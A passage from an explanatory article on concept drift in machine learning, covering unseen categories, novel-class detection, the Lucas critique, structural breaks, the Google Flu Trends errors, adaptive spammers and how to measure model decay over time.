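Another option is to group rare codes under a shared "other" value before training and add new codes to that group as they appear. This works well if new codes resemble the old rare ones, which happens to be nearly true here, but badly if a new code is a large piece of a common one. If electronics were split in two, the half with the new code would get a 6% forecast even though its shops hadn't changed.

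Hashing uses a fixed formula to assign any text to one of a limited number of buckets, so it always works for new codes, but two codes may land in the same bucket (a collision). With 1,000 known codes, a new code has about a 10% chance of landing in an occupied bucket if there are 10,000 buckets, and a 63% chance if there are 1,000. A new code that lands in an empty bucket has no learned effect, much like a row of zeros.

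Target encoding replaces each code with a number based on its average outcome. In Zumel and Mount's version for numerical outcomes, the number is

impact(code) = E[Y | code] − E[Y]

where E means the average. For a yes-or-no outcome they use log odds instead of averages. An unseen code normally gets an impact of zero, so the model can't distinguish it from a familiar code with an average fraud rate.

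Target encoding can also make a model give too much weight to the codes. Zumel and Mount created 3,000 records with four features, each with 500 categories. Two of the features were pure noise. When they computed the encoding and fitted the model on the same records, accuracy was 96.3% on those records but 75.3% on new ones. When they used separate records for the two steps, the corresponding figures were 87.2% and 86.6%.

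Learned embeddings give each value a row of numbers that training adjusts, so a value unseen in training has no row. A program can stop with an error, use a shared row for all unknown values, or add a new row with random starting numbers. Adding rows makes the table keep growing, and each new row produces arbitrary forecasts until enough outcomes arrive to train it. A shared row is no better than a random one if no training record used it.

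Zumel and Mount point out that any one new value is usually too rare to affect overall accuracy much. The exception is a field such as the US zip code, with about 40,000 values, where the rare ones add up to a large share of the data.

### Hash embeddings that keep track of uncertainty

A model that keeps learning can correct its first forecasts for a new value, but with hashing, these corrections may make its forecasts for old values worse. If hashing assigns a new merchant the same row of numbers as an old one, each update for the new merchant also changes the forecast for the old one.

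*Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (Li, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses this by replacing each number in the table with a bell curve, which has a mean and a spread. Three hash functions pick three rows for each value, and the model combines those rows. Two values may share one row but seldom share all three.

The first training data narrow the curves. For each later batch, the method uses the current curves as its starting belief and chooses new ones, q, that maximize

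expected log-likelihood of the new data − KL(q, old curves)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the new curves have moved from the old. Moving a number with a narrow curve incurs a large penalty, so well-established numbers change little, while uncertain ones adapt quickly. The rest of the network stays fixed. If the calculations were exact, the order in which the data arrive would not matter. The actual system uses approximations, so this is only roughly true.

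Li and colleagues compared the method with ordinary hash embeddings, trained at up to three speeds, and with a probabilistic table that gives every value its own row. The first four datasets in the table are for classification. In Retail, the model predicts the quantity of each product sold, and in MovieLens it predicts film ratings on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Data | Measure | Best ordinary hashing | Probabilistic hashing | Own row for each value | Memory relative to own rows |
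|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 82.2% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 9% |
| Bank | Accuracy | 89.7% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 20% |
| Mushroom | Accuracy | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 62% |
| Covertype | Accuracy | 63.5% | 64.3% | 64.0% | 20% |
| Retail | Average error | 22.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2% |
| MovieLens | Average error | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 4% |

The classification results measure forgetting more than the handling of new values, because the models had already seen every category when the stream began. Retail and MovieLens are better tests, since new products, users and films kept arriving. The gain was small on MovieLens and large on Retail, partly because ordinary hashing was unstable on Retail, where its error varied by about 20 between runs.

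Li and colleagues suggest that the method can work better than giving each value its own row, because a new value starts from shared numbers that are already partly trained, while a new row starts untrained. Even so, the method's first forecast for a new merchant comes from rows trained on other merchants' data.

### Why a fixed list of outcomes must fail

A classifier with a fixed list of outcomes divides all the probability among them. In early 2020, a program that could choose only among influenza, bacterial pneumonia and other known diseases had to give one of those answers for a COVID-19 patient.

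If a classifier is 95% accurate on known classes and a new class makes up 8% of cases, its overall accuracy is 0.92 × 95% = 87.4%. More training on the old classes can raise the 95%, but the classifier will keep getting the 8% wrong until the new class is added to its list of classes.

Adding an "unknown" answer helps only if the program uses it selectively. Let c be the share of new-class cases that it flags as unknown, and f the share of known cases that it flags by mistake. If a correct flag counts as a right answer and the mistaken flags fall evenly on known cases, then

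accuracy = 0.874 × (1 − f) + 0.08 × c

If the program flags 90% of new cases and 3% of known ones, accuracy rises to 92%. If it flags 50% of new cases and 10% of known ones, accuracy falls to 82.7%, which is worse than having no detector. To break even, it must flag new cases at almost 11 times the rate of known ones. A hospital might still accept more false alarms, because missing a new disease can do more harm than reviewing a familiar one.

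### Finding a new class before anyone names it

Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) describe a method called ECSMiner in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*. It looks for groups of cases that are far from every known class but close to one another. The journal version appeared in 2011, and researchers still use the method for comparison.

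The method trains a classifier on each block of 2,000 labeled records and keeps the best six, which vote on new cases. It also summarizes each block as about 50 clusters, storing the center and radius of each. If a new case falls inside any cluster, the classifiers label it as usual. A case outside all of them may be noise, drift in a known class or the start of a new class, so the method holds it for later.

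For each waiting case, the method computes a (the average distance to its nearest neighbors in the waiting area) and b (the average distance to its nearest neighbors in the closest known class). Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a = 2 and b = 8, the score is 0.75. A positive score means the case is closer to other unexplained cases than to any known class. The method announces a new class when more than 50 cases have positive scores according to all six classifiers. In the main tests, it had to decide on each case within 400 records of its arrival, while the true label arrived after 1,000.

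With decision trees as classifiers, ECSMiner missed 1% of new-class cases in network attack data and 0.2% in forest data, which the researchers had arranged so that new types kept appearing. The better of two versions of an earlier detector missed 13.2% and 30.7%, respectively. On the forest data, ECSMiner wrongly flagged more known cases as new (3% against 1.1%), but its total error was lower (4.7% against 7.9%).

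The 50-case threshold prevents many false alarms, but it also means the method can't recognize a new disease from its first few patients. If two new classes arrive together, the method treats them as one. *Detecting recurring and novel classes in concept-drifting data streams* (Masud, Al-Khateeb and colleagues, 2011) found that existing methods wrongly labeled classes as new when they returned after a long absence.

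More recent methods often use neural networks. In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, Komorniczak (2026) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. The method flags records whose reconstruction error would be unusual for the original data. To save memory, it stores only the reconstruction error for each reference record.

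Komorniczak tested it on artificial data with 50 features, against ECSMiner, another clustering method called MINAS, and simpler baselines. None of the methods received labels after the first 200 records. The table shows results for streams with five new classes.

| Method | New cases caught, classes close together | New cases caught, classes far apart | Known cases wrongly flagged, classes far apart |
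|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 47% | 99.6% | 31% |
| MINAS | 6% | 80% | 3% |
| Autoencoder | 42% | 92% | 16% |

All three methods missed more than half of the new cases when the classes were close together. For example, a COVID-19 patient's symptoms and test results can look like influenza, and no method can tell the two diseases apart if the recorded features don't differ. Low confidence is also an unreliable signal. A baseline that flagged every case with classifier confidence below 90% caught only 47% to 58% of new cases in the reported settings.

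When classes were far apart, MINAS and the autoencoder had almost the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on known and new cases. This average greatly understates the effect of false flags on overall accuracy when new classes are uncommon. In the 8% example, MINAS's rates would raise overall accuracy from 87.4% to about 91%, while the autoencoder's would lower it to about 81%.

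### Is the list growing, or are some values just rare?

A value can be new to a dataset without being new to the world. A hospital may record a rare disease for the first time this year although its frequency hasn't changed. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, predicts how often this should happen. If n is the number of records and M₁ the number of values that occur exactly once, the chance that the next record has an unseen value is about

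M₁ / n

If 150 of 10,000 records have a value that occurs only once, about 1.5% of the next records should have a new value even without drift. This is because a record picked at random from the 10,000 has a 1.5% chance of having a value that none of the other 9,999 have.

We would then expect about 15 of the next 1,000 records to have values absent from the original 10,000. Chance variation is about 4 in either direction, so 20 would be unremarkable, while 60 would be strong evidence that something had changed. If 45 of the 60 share one code, someone has probably introduced a new category. If nearly all the values differ from one another, the company may have entered a new market, or a change in formatting may have made old values look new.

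The calculation assumes that records are independent. One customer who makes 30 purchases at a new shop can trigger a false alarm, so counting customers may be better than counting purchases.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to outcomes. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, designed to include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Standard versions include only labels that have already occurred, so they can't achieve that rate if more than 10% of new cases have unseen labels. Xie and colleagues add a "joker" that stands for every unseen label, and leave it out when a test based on the Good–Turing estimate gives enough evidence that the label is a known one. Their guarantee assumes that every ordering of the data is equally likely, so it covers labels that are unseen because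 they are rare, but not labels that appear because of drift.

### RankShift: which category changed?

The Good–Turing method checks only for unseen values, so it would have missed the sudden rise of B97.29, a known code, in early 2020. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a method from Microsoft that compares each category's share of a recent window with its share of normal reference data. The method is related to the population stability index used in banking.

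Dividing by a reference share of zero is impossible, so RankShift first adds a tiny amount to every category. If category i occurs rᵢ times among R reference records and there are C categories, its smoothed share is

qᵢ = (rᵢ + 1/C) / (R + 1)

If pᵢ is the category's share in the new window, its contribution to the score is

cᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

The total score is the sum of these contributions, so the method identifies the categories responsible by listing the largest contributions among those whose share grew. In Ahmed's example, one source's share of failed sign-ins rises from 2% to 30% while the total number of failed sign-ins stays the same. Its contribution is 0.28² / 0.02 = 3.92 out of a total of 4.00. A rise from 50% to 78%, also 28 points, would contribute only 0.16, because the score gives much more weight to rare categories.

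RankShift decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the score with scores from separate normal windows. If 4 of 199 normal windows scored at least as high, the result is (4 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 2.5%, and a system set to a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm.

Ahmed compared RankShift with an autoencoder on three public sets of computer logs. RankShift's AUROC was 0.999 on HDFS, against 1.000 for the autoencoder, and 0.983 on Thunderbird, against 0.949. It did worse on BGL, a set of supercomputer logs, with 0.699 against 0.864. This was partly because the reference was old. With BGL windows split at random instead of by date, RankShift reached 0.923.

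With the target false-alarm rate set at 5%, the actual rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.6%. The method detected all the anomalies in HDFS and 76% in BGL, but only 21% in Thunderbird. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will detect many anomalies when the false-alarm limit is strict.

In another experiment, Ahmed moved an average of 18.5% of the events in BGL windows from one category to another without changing the total number of events. When all the moved events went into rare categories, RankShift's AUROC was 0.787, slightly above the autoencoder's 0.771. When they all went into common categories, RankShift's was 0.398, which is worse than guessing, and the autoencoder's was 0.594.

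RankShift is particularly weak at handling completely new values because it fixes its list of categories in advance and can put everything else under "OTHER." In a test on network attacks, none of the attackers' addresses was on its list of 2,048. RankShift's top five candidates included 22.8% of the true sources, while ranking addresses by their current counts found 64.4%.

A hospital using the method in March 2020 would probably have seen B97.29 near the top of its list. In April, U07.1 would have been counted only as "OTHER" unless someone had added it, so it makes sense to also count the raw values in that group.

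## How do social and economic changes alter what a model has learned?

A hospital can add U07.1, the code for COVID-19, to its list because someone announced it, but most social and economic changes don't show up in any data field. A lender's application file may have had the same columns in 2019 and 2022, with none for the interest rates, prices, laws and habits that changed in between.

Widmer and Kubat's idea of hidden context covers all of these. Write c for the unrecorded circumstances and Pₜ for probabilities at time t. A model that receives only x learns

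Pₜ(Y|X=x) = Σ P(Y|X=x, C=c) Pₜ(C=c|X=x), summed over every c

A learned rule can go out of date even if people respond to each set of circumstances as they always have, meaning P(Y|X,C) stays the same. The rule averages over the circumstances of the training period, so it becomes outdated when some of them become more common.

Widmer and Kubat describe a real case in which a program learned when to move work from an overloaded computer in a cluster to an idle one. The program received only the queue lengths for processors and disks. But whether a given queue length meant overload depended on the work the computers were doing, for example on how often it used the disk. When the work changed, the same queue lengths required a different decision.

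*Extracting Hidden Context*, by Harries, Sammut and Horn, gives the example of financial markets, whose behavior can change with interest rates, inflation, budget announcements and political events. An analyst could add several of these to the data as columns, and they would no longer be hidden from the model.

### People respond to policy

Economists faced this problem before most machine learning researchers did. By the early 1970s they were using large statistical models to forecast the economy and compare policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models were good at forecasting a few months ahead but useless for comparing policies. The models' equations summarize people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the equations. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

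His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In Lucas's model, sellers know the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they have to guess whether demand for their product has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or whether everything has become more expensive, which isn't. Averaged over all sellers, the result is

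output above normal = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to a price they think is favorable, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist with data from this period would find a reliable relationship between inflation and output, and might advise the government to hold inflation at 4% to keep output high. But once sellers expect 4%, the same inflation gives no extra output, so the policy itself has caused concept drift.

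The strength of the relationship can change too. Lucas derived

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is one half. If a new policy makes general prices more erratic and triples σ², θ falls to one quarter, and a surprise rise in prices has only half its former effect on output.

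People's response to a policy also depends on how long they expect it to last. Lucas considered a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. If companies expect the credit to end soon, they hurry to buy. He calculated that, in an extreme case, a short-lived credit could have about seven times the immediate effect of a permanent one. For a credit that lasts one year on average and returns after about five, the ratio was roughly 4.5.

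The same reasoning applies to a store's demand model. If the model learned how price affects purchases from temporary discounts, part of the effect it learned comes from customers stocking up. A tariff that raises the price for years gives them no such reason to stock up, so the model will probably overestimate the fall in purchases. If customers hear about the tariff in advance, they may buy early, so sales rise just before the price does.

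Lucas considered his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. Forecasters already refit their equations often and seldom used data from before 1947. If their recent forecasts had been too high, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. He also noted that some drift, such as changes in production due to new technology, has nothing to do with expectations.

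### Structural breaks

Economists call a lasting change in the coefficients of an equation a structural break. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one equation to the whole period and then two separate ones to the data before and after the date. Two equations always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better than chance would explain:

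F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors for the single equation, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate equations, k is the number of coefficients in each equation, and n is the number of observations. With 120 months of data, two coefficients, S = 150 and S₁ + S₂ = 115, F is about 17.7. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.1 only about 5% of the time.

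An analyst who picks the break date after looking at the data will find breaks too easily, because even a stable series has some point where it seems to change most. To correct for this, the Quandt likelihood ratio test computes a statistic for every date in the middle part of the sample and compares the largest with a stricter threshold.

A trend is not a break. Suppose household incomes double over twenty years and people spend 90% of their income throughout. Both series look very different at the end, but the rule "spending is 0.9 times income" still works. If incomes stay flat and people start to spend only 80%, there is no trend in income but the rule is wrong. (A trend can still hurt some models. A decision tree trained on incomes up to $50,000 gives everyone above that level the same forecast.)

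Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, measured how common unstable relationships are. They collected 76 monthly series for the US economy from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices and interest rates, and converted most of them to monthly changes or growth rates so that long-run growth wouldn't look like instability. For each of the 5,700 ordered pairs of series, they tested whether the equation that forecasts one series from its own past and the other's had stayed the same.

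| Test | What it looks for | Pairs with signs of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Nyblom | Coefficients that wander over time | Over 70% |
| Nyblom, adjusted for changes in volatility | The same | Almost 60% |
| Quandt | A single break at an unknown date | About 60% |
| CUSUM | Forecast errors that build up in one direction | Few |

If all the relationships had been stable, each test would have flagged about 10% of the pairs. The pairs aren't independent, since each series appears in 150 of them, so a few very unstable series can account for many of the flagged pairs. For five of the seven price series, the Quandt test flagged every equation that forecast them. The estimated breaks clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81, both periods of recession and high inflation.

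Some relationships seem to have been temporary. Over the whole period, oil prices helped predict only 23% of the other series, but the Quandt test found instability in 61% of those equations. If oil prices predict inflation in one decade and nothing in the next, they can look useless when the two decades are averaged.

The abstract of the version published in 1996, *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations*, is more cautious and reports substantial instability in a significant fraction of the relationships. Rossi (2021), in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, cites the work as evidence of instability in a wide variety of macroeconomic and financial series.

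### Words, habits and visits to the doctor

Social change affects text models by changing what words mean. In the 1850s, people used "awful" in much the same way as "majestic" and "solemn." By the 1900s, they used it more like "terrible" and "horrible." Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, use this example to explain semantic shift, their term for changes in word meaning. A word can gain new meanings or lose old ones, and its connotations can become more positive or more negative.

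Researchers often measure changes in how a word is used by turning the word into a list of numbers for each period, based on the words that appear near it, and then comparing the lists. Some shifts take decades, but Garcia and colleagues cite work that found shifts within weeks, or even minutes or hours. Such findings are hard to check because only one dataset in the 48 papers they reviewed had labels showing when drift happened, and those labels marked changes of sentiment during a soccer match.

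A change in what people write about can also make a model less accurate, even if words keep their dictionary meanings. Before 2020, someone who searched for "Wuhan" probably wanted travel information, and afterward probably wanted to read about the origin of COVID-19. Similarly, a program that rates the mood of messages may have learned to treat "positive" as a good sign, and then misread messages from thousands of people who have tested positive. If the program only counts words, this is concept drift, because the same word now goes with a different mood. If it could recognize the topic, the increase in messages about illness would be only covariate shift.

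COVID-19 changed many habits and rules within weeks, as shops closed, people stayed home and hospitals postponed routine operations. The store that flags customers as inactive after 90 days without a purchase has 8,000 active customers, of whom 8.75% will leave, and 2,000 inactive ones, of whom 60% will leave. Suppose half of the active customers shop only in person, and the store's branches close for three months.

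Those 4,000 people all become inactive, though most will return when the branches reopen. If they leave at the usual rate for active customers, the inactive group now has 6,000 members, of whom 1,550, or about 26%, will leave. The old model still assigns each inactive customer a 60% risk, so it forecasts 3,950 departures in total, while the real number is still 1,900. Going 90 days without a purchase is now a much weaker sign that a customer will leave, even though the definition of "inactive" is the same and customers are as loyal as before.

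Pandemic relief also changed what lenders could infer from a clean credit record. The CARES Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2020, generally required lenders to keep reporting borrowers as up to date if they were up to date before getting payment relief. A clean recent record had been evidence that a borrower could afford the payments, but for a borrower with relief, it was now mostly evidence of their ability to pay before the pandemic.

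Health statistics depend on who goes to the doctor as well as on who is ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu by the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. If 30 out of 1,000 visits are for these symptoms, the rate is 3%. If people then put off half of their other visits, the rate rises to 30 out of 515, or 5.8%, even though there are no more cases of flu. A model that uses this rate as an input or an outcome would wrongly indicate an epidemic.

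### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google began to estimate the CDC's flu rate from people's searches. The CDC's figures came out one to two weeks late, while Google's took about a day. To build the model, engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with flu rates from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) checks Google's estimates for ten flu seasons. Nationally, the original model explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in flu rates during the years used to build it, but 64% afterward. The next table compares each outbreak's highest weekly flu rate with the peak of Google's estimates. For New York City, the flu rates come from emergency departments, and the original model's estimate is for the whole state.

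| Outbreak | Google model | Peak in health data | Peak in Google's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| New York City, spring 2009 | Original | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| US, autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| US, 2012/13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| New York City, 2012/13 | Updated | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The original Google Flu Trends model detected only about 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level during the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google then rebuilt the model using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. The new version did well that autumn, but in 2012/13 it overestimated the illness above the normal level by a factor of 2.7.

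Even in that season, the estimates rose and fell with the real rates and explained 90% of their variation. Because the timing was roughly right, a team that tracked only the correlation would have had little reason to suspect that the estimates of how much flu there was were wrong.

The two failures probably have different causes. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by researchers at Google and the CDC, describes the 2009 pandemic as the first chance to evaluate the system outside a seasonal outbreak. Until then, flu had always come with winter, and so had many other things that people search for. With 50 million candidate searches and only a few years of data, some will match flu rates just because both follow the calendar. Such a search has no real relationship to flu, so it would fail in a spring epidemic even if nobody's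 behavior had changed. People may also have searched differently because of the pandemic, which is how *When Google got flu wrong*, a 2013 news article in *Nature*, explains the 2009 error.

Google's engineers suggested that the model's errors in 2012/13 arose because heavy media coverage of a severe flu season led worried people to search for flu when they weren't ill. Several researchers gave *Nature* a similar explanation. In this account, the amount of news coverage is the hidden context.

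The timing doesn't fit well, though. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011, so the problem began more than a year before that winter's coverage. Olson and colleagues also found that in the 2011/12 season the model's estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC's did. Earlier flu scares hadn't caused such a long run of errors either.

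Google had also changed its search engine. In 2011 it started to suggest related searches, and in early 2012 it started to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a fever or cough. Someone who looked up a cough might now click on a suggested search about flu, and the model would count it. Any resulting error would come from a change in the product that generated the data, which is closer to the earlier example of new logging software than to a change in public mood.

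Both causes may have contributed, and news coverage could well have made the peak of 2012/13 worse. Google never published the full list of 45 searches, so outsiders couldn't check the explanations search by search. Olson and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the epidemics differed from those of the training years in timing, geography and the ages of the people affected.

Google ended Flu Trends in 2015, but the search data still had some value. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue that earlier studies made its errors look worse than they were by comparing its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which weren't available at the time. The CDC's first figures also contain errors, because doctors report late. Outside the 2012/13 flu season, the mean squared error of Google's estimates was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures.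 In 2012/13, it was 33 times that of the CDC's first figures.

Kandula and Shaman then corrected Google's estimates with a model that compared them with CDC figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Searches still contained plenty of information about flu, but the relationship between searches and illness had changed. Recent CDC figures were enough to correct for much of that change, whatever its cause.

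### Opponents who adapt

Unlike flu patients, spammers and fraudsters have a reason to mislead a model. When a filter starts to block their messages or payments, they change whatever gave them away.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 messages are spam, and the word "lottery" appears in 150 of the spam messages and 5 of the legitimate ones. Then 97% of messages with the word are spam, compared with 6% of those without it. A filter that blocks the word stops three quarters of the spam. The spammers notice and remove the word from 140 messages. Now only 67% of messages with the word are spam, compared with 19% of those without it. The filter now stops 5% of the spam, although the amount of spam hasn't changed.

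Spam can change in a similar way even if no individual spammer learns to avoid the word, because those who use it may make no money and give up, leaving the others in business. Fraud changes in the same way. If a bank examines every payment above a certain amount, a larger share of the remaining fraud will be below that amount.

This resembles the Lucas critique, since people are responding to a rule, but spammers are responding to the model itself. Taxpayers would respond to a tax even if no one had modeled them. A better filter gives spammers more reason to change, and they can change again after each new version. A clue can also become less useful because a new tool has become cheap. A filter that treats clumsy grammar as a sign of fraud will do worse once fraudsters have language models to write their messages.

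There is a theoretical limit to how much change any learner can follow. Widmer and Kubat recount an extreme case from other researchers that no algorithm can track, in which the right answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. Real opponents have less freedom because they still need to achieve something. A spammer can easily drop a word but has to leave the reader some way to respond, and a thief has to move the money somewhere. Features tied to those needs are likely to stay useful for longer than features of style.

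### Does every human process drift?

A common argument for periodic retraining is that every model of human activity will drift sooner or later because human behavior, unlike the physical world, isn't governed by fixed laws. The evidence so far supports part of this argument. Lucas gives a reason to expect drift wherever people act on their expectations, and Stock and Watson found signs of it in most of the relationships they tested. Drift is close to certain where a model has opponents.

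Not every forecasting equation shows detectable drift, and detectable drift is sometimes too small to matter. Apart from one test that also reacts to changes in volatility, none of Stock and Watson's tests detected instability in the equations that forecast business failures or government finances from their own past values. These equations may still have changed, because tests can miss changes, especially small ones.

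Stock and Watson's forecasting experiment is more informative. For each of the 76 series, they fitted an equation to data up to the end of 1978 and used it unchanged to forecast one month ahead through 1993, a period that began with very high inflation and a deep recession. They compared this fixed equation with one that they refit every month on all the data so far. Both used only the series' own past. Over the 15 years, the fixed equation's squared error ranged from 4% lower to 16% higher than the updated one's, depending on the series.

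Results varied more when they added a second series. They compared 16 forecasting methods for each pair of series. For real personal income, methods that updated their coefficients forecast best in 97% of the pairs. For the exchange rate, a frozen equation forecast best in 88%. Monthly movements in exchange rates are notoriously hard to predict, so there may have been little relationship to change. In a small fraction of pairs, though, frozen equations did very badly.

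Clinical data also include some relationships that last, because the causes of illness change slowly even when people change how they run hospitals. The Boston random forest trained only on 2001–2002 data, for example, still predicted deaths reasonably well in 2012 when it used the expert groups.

Whether a process drifts also depends on what the model's developers record, as with the lender's group field. Suppose 3% of borrowers with variable-rate loans default each year when interest rates are low, and 9% when they are high. Interest rates were low in 80% of the training data, and then they rise and stay high.

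| Model | What it learned | Forecast when rates are high | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the interest rate | 4.2% for everyone | 4.2% | 9% |
| With the interest rate | 3% if low, 9% if high | 9% | 9% |

For the first model, this is concept drift, because the same applicant is now more than twice as likely to default. For the second, it is covariate shift, because high rates have become more common but the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has not changed. Similarly, adding the month as an input to a sales model lets it account for seasonal changes, so the December rush no longer looks like a change in what customers want.

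For economic policy, Lucas similarly suggested treating the coefficients as a function of the policy rule and estimating that function from past changes. He thought this could work if the government announced its rules and people understood them, but not if policy was a series of unexplained decisions.

Sometimes nobody knows which context matters. A method called Splice, by Harries and colleagues, uses time to look for it:

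1. It trains a decision tree with the date as one of the inputs. Wherever the tree splits on a date, the context may have changed.
2. It tests the rules from each period on every other period, and groups together the periods in which the same rules work.
3. It trains a new model on each group, this time without the date.

Splice can combine data from two periods of high interest rates ten years apart, even if it isn't given the interest rate. A simple version predicts with whichever model did best on the last five cases. Harries and colleagues tested this version on artificial data with the same shifting concepts that Schlimmer and Granger had used to test STAGGER. It usually picked the right model, but its accuracy dropped briefly and sharply at each change because it needs a few outcomes to detect that the context has changed.

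Taken far enough, this approach makes it impossible to test the claim that every human process drifts, because anyone can describe a changing relationship as a fixed one with the date as an input. That description doesn't help forecast next year, because no training record has next year's date. Context turns concept drift into a manageable covariate shift only if the training data include similar conditions. The lender's second model can handle high interest rates because it was trained on examples of them, but if rates rise to a level that none of the borrowers in its training data faced, it has to extrapolate.

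More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. A lender may have records of a million loans, but if they all come from a decade with one recession, it has only one example of a recession. It can't tell from these records which effects are common to recessions and which came from that one's particular interest rates, government aid and mix of lost jobs.

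## How fast do models lose accuracy after training?

A lender can estimate how long a model will stay accurate by using its past loan records. For example, it trains a model on loans up to the end of 2015, tests it separately on loans from each later year, then repeats the process with other training cutoff dates. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats the results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each test period. These tables are usually small because organizations seldom have more than 10 to 20 models and datasets.

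Write A(t,u) for the accuracy, in period u, of a model trained on period t. The obvious measure of decay is the drop from A(t,t) to A(t,u), but a model can also do worse because the later cases are harder. In a recession, more defaults may depend on who happens to lose a job, and even a brand-new model can't predict that from an application form. Comparing the old model with a fresh one, trained on period u and tested on other cases from the same period, separates the two causes:

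A(t,t) − A(t,u) = [A(t,t) − A(u,u)] + [A(u,u) − A(t,u)]

The first bracket is the change in difficulty and the second is the loss from the model's age. If the 2015 model predicts 90% of loans correctly in 2015 and 80% in 2020, while a model trained in 2020 predicts 83% correctly that year, then 7 of the 10 lost points come from harder cases and retraining can recover only about 3.

Both models need similar amounts of training data for a fair comparison. The fresh model also has an unrealistic advantage, because no lender could have trained on 2020's loans before deciding whom to lend to that year.

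Models that keep learning have no single training date, so they need a different test. Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation, in which each record is used first to test the model and then to train it. An error rate calculated over all records can hide a recent drop in accuracy. If a model gets 10% of its first 10,000 records wrong and 30% of the next 1,000, its overall error rate is still only 11.8%. Some versions therefore count only the most recent records or give older errors less weight.

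### Why shuffled data hide decay

Many researchers hold out a random sample of their records for testing, which can hide how much accuracy a model will lose after training. Suppose group B's default rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over a year. A model trained on a random half of the year's loans learns a rate of about 15%. That matches the rate in the other half, so the model looks accurate, but the next borrowers default at a rate of 20%. If the records include an application number that rises through the year, the model may even learn each month's rate, which improves its test score without helping it predict next year's defaults.

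In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models on tabular data. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-ordered test. They then assembled eight industry datasets on problems such as loan defaults, house prices and delivery times, and compared four models on time-ordered and shuffled splits of the same sizes.

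Models generally performed worse in the time-ordered tests, as the Boston hospital's random forest did, and their ranking changed. XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that it may have used clues about time in the shuffled data. A company that uses a shuffled test to choose a model may therefore choose the wrong one.

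### A scan of 1,010 health predictions

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) compared old models with newly trained ones on data from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The models predicted whether a patient would have a given diagnosis, abnormal laboratory result or procedure in the next three months.

For each outcome and year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one model on the previous year and one on the current year, then tested both on other data from the current year. A task counted as shifted if the fresh model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference passed a statistical test. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.)

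Only 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Of the other 36, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these shifted because the way results were recorded had changed. For example, between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the results under different codes. When the researchers combined all six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 in 2018.

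Ji and colleagues also tried simply checking whether the old model did worse than it had the year before. This flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them the comparison with a fresh model showed no shift. It also missed 61 of the 98 tasks that had shifted. For example, the 2019 model for predicting colonoscopies had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a fresh 2020 model did much better still.

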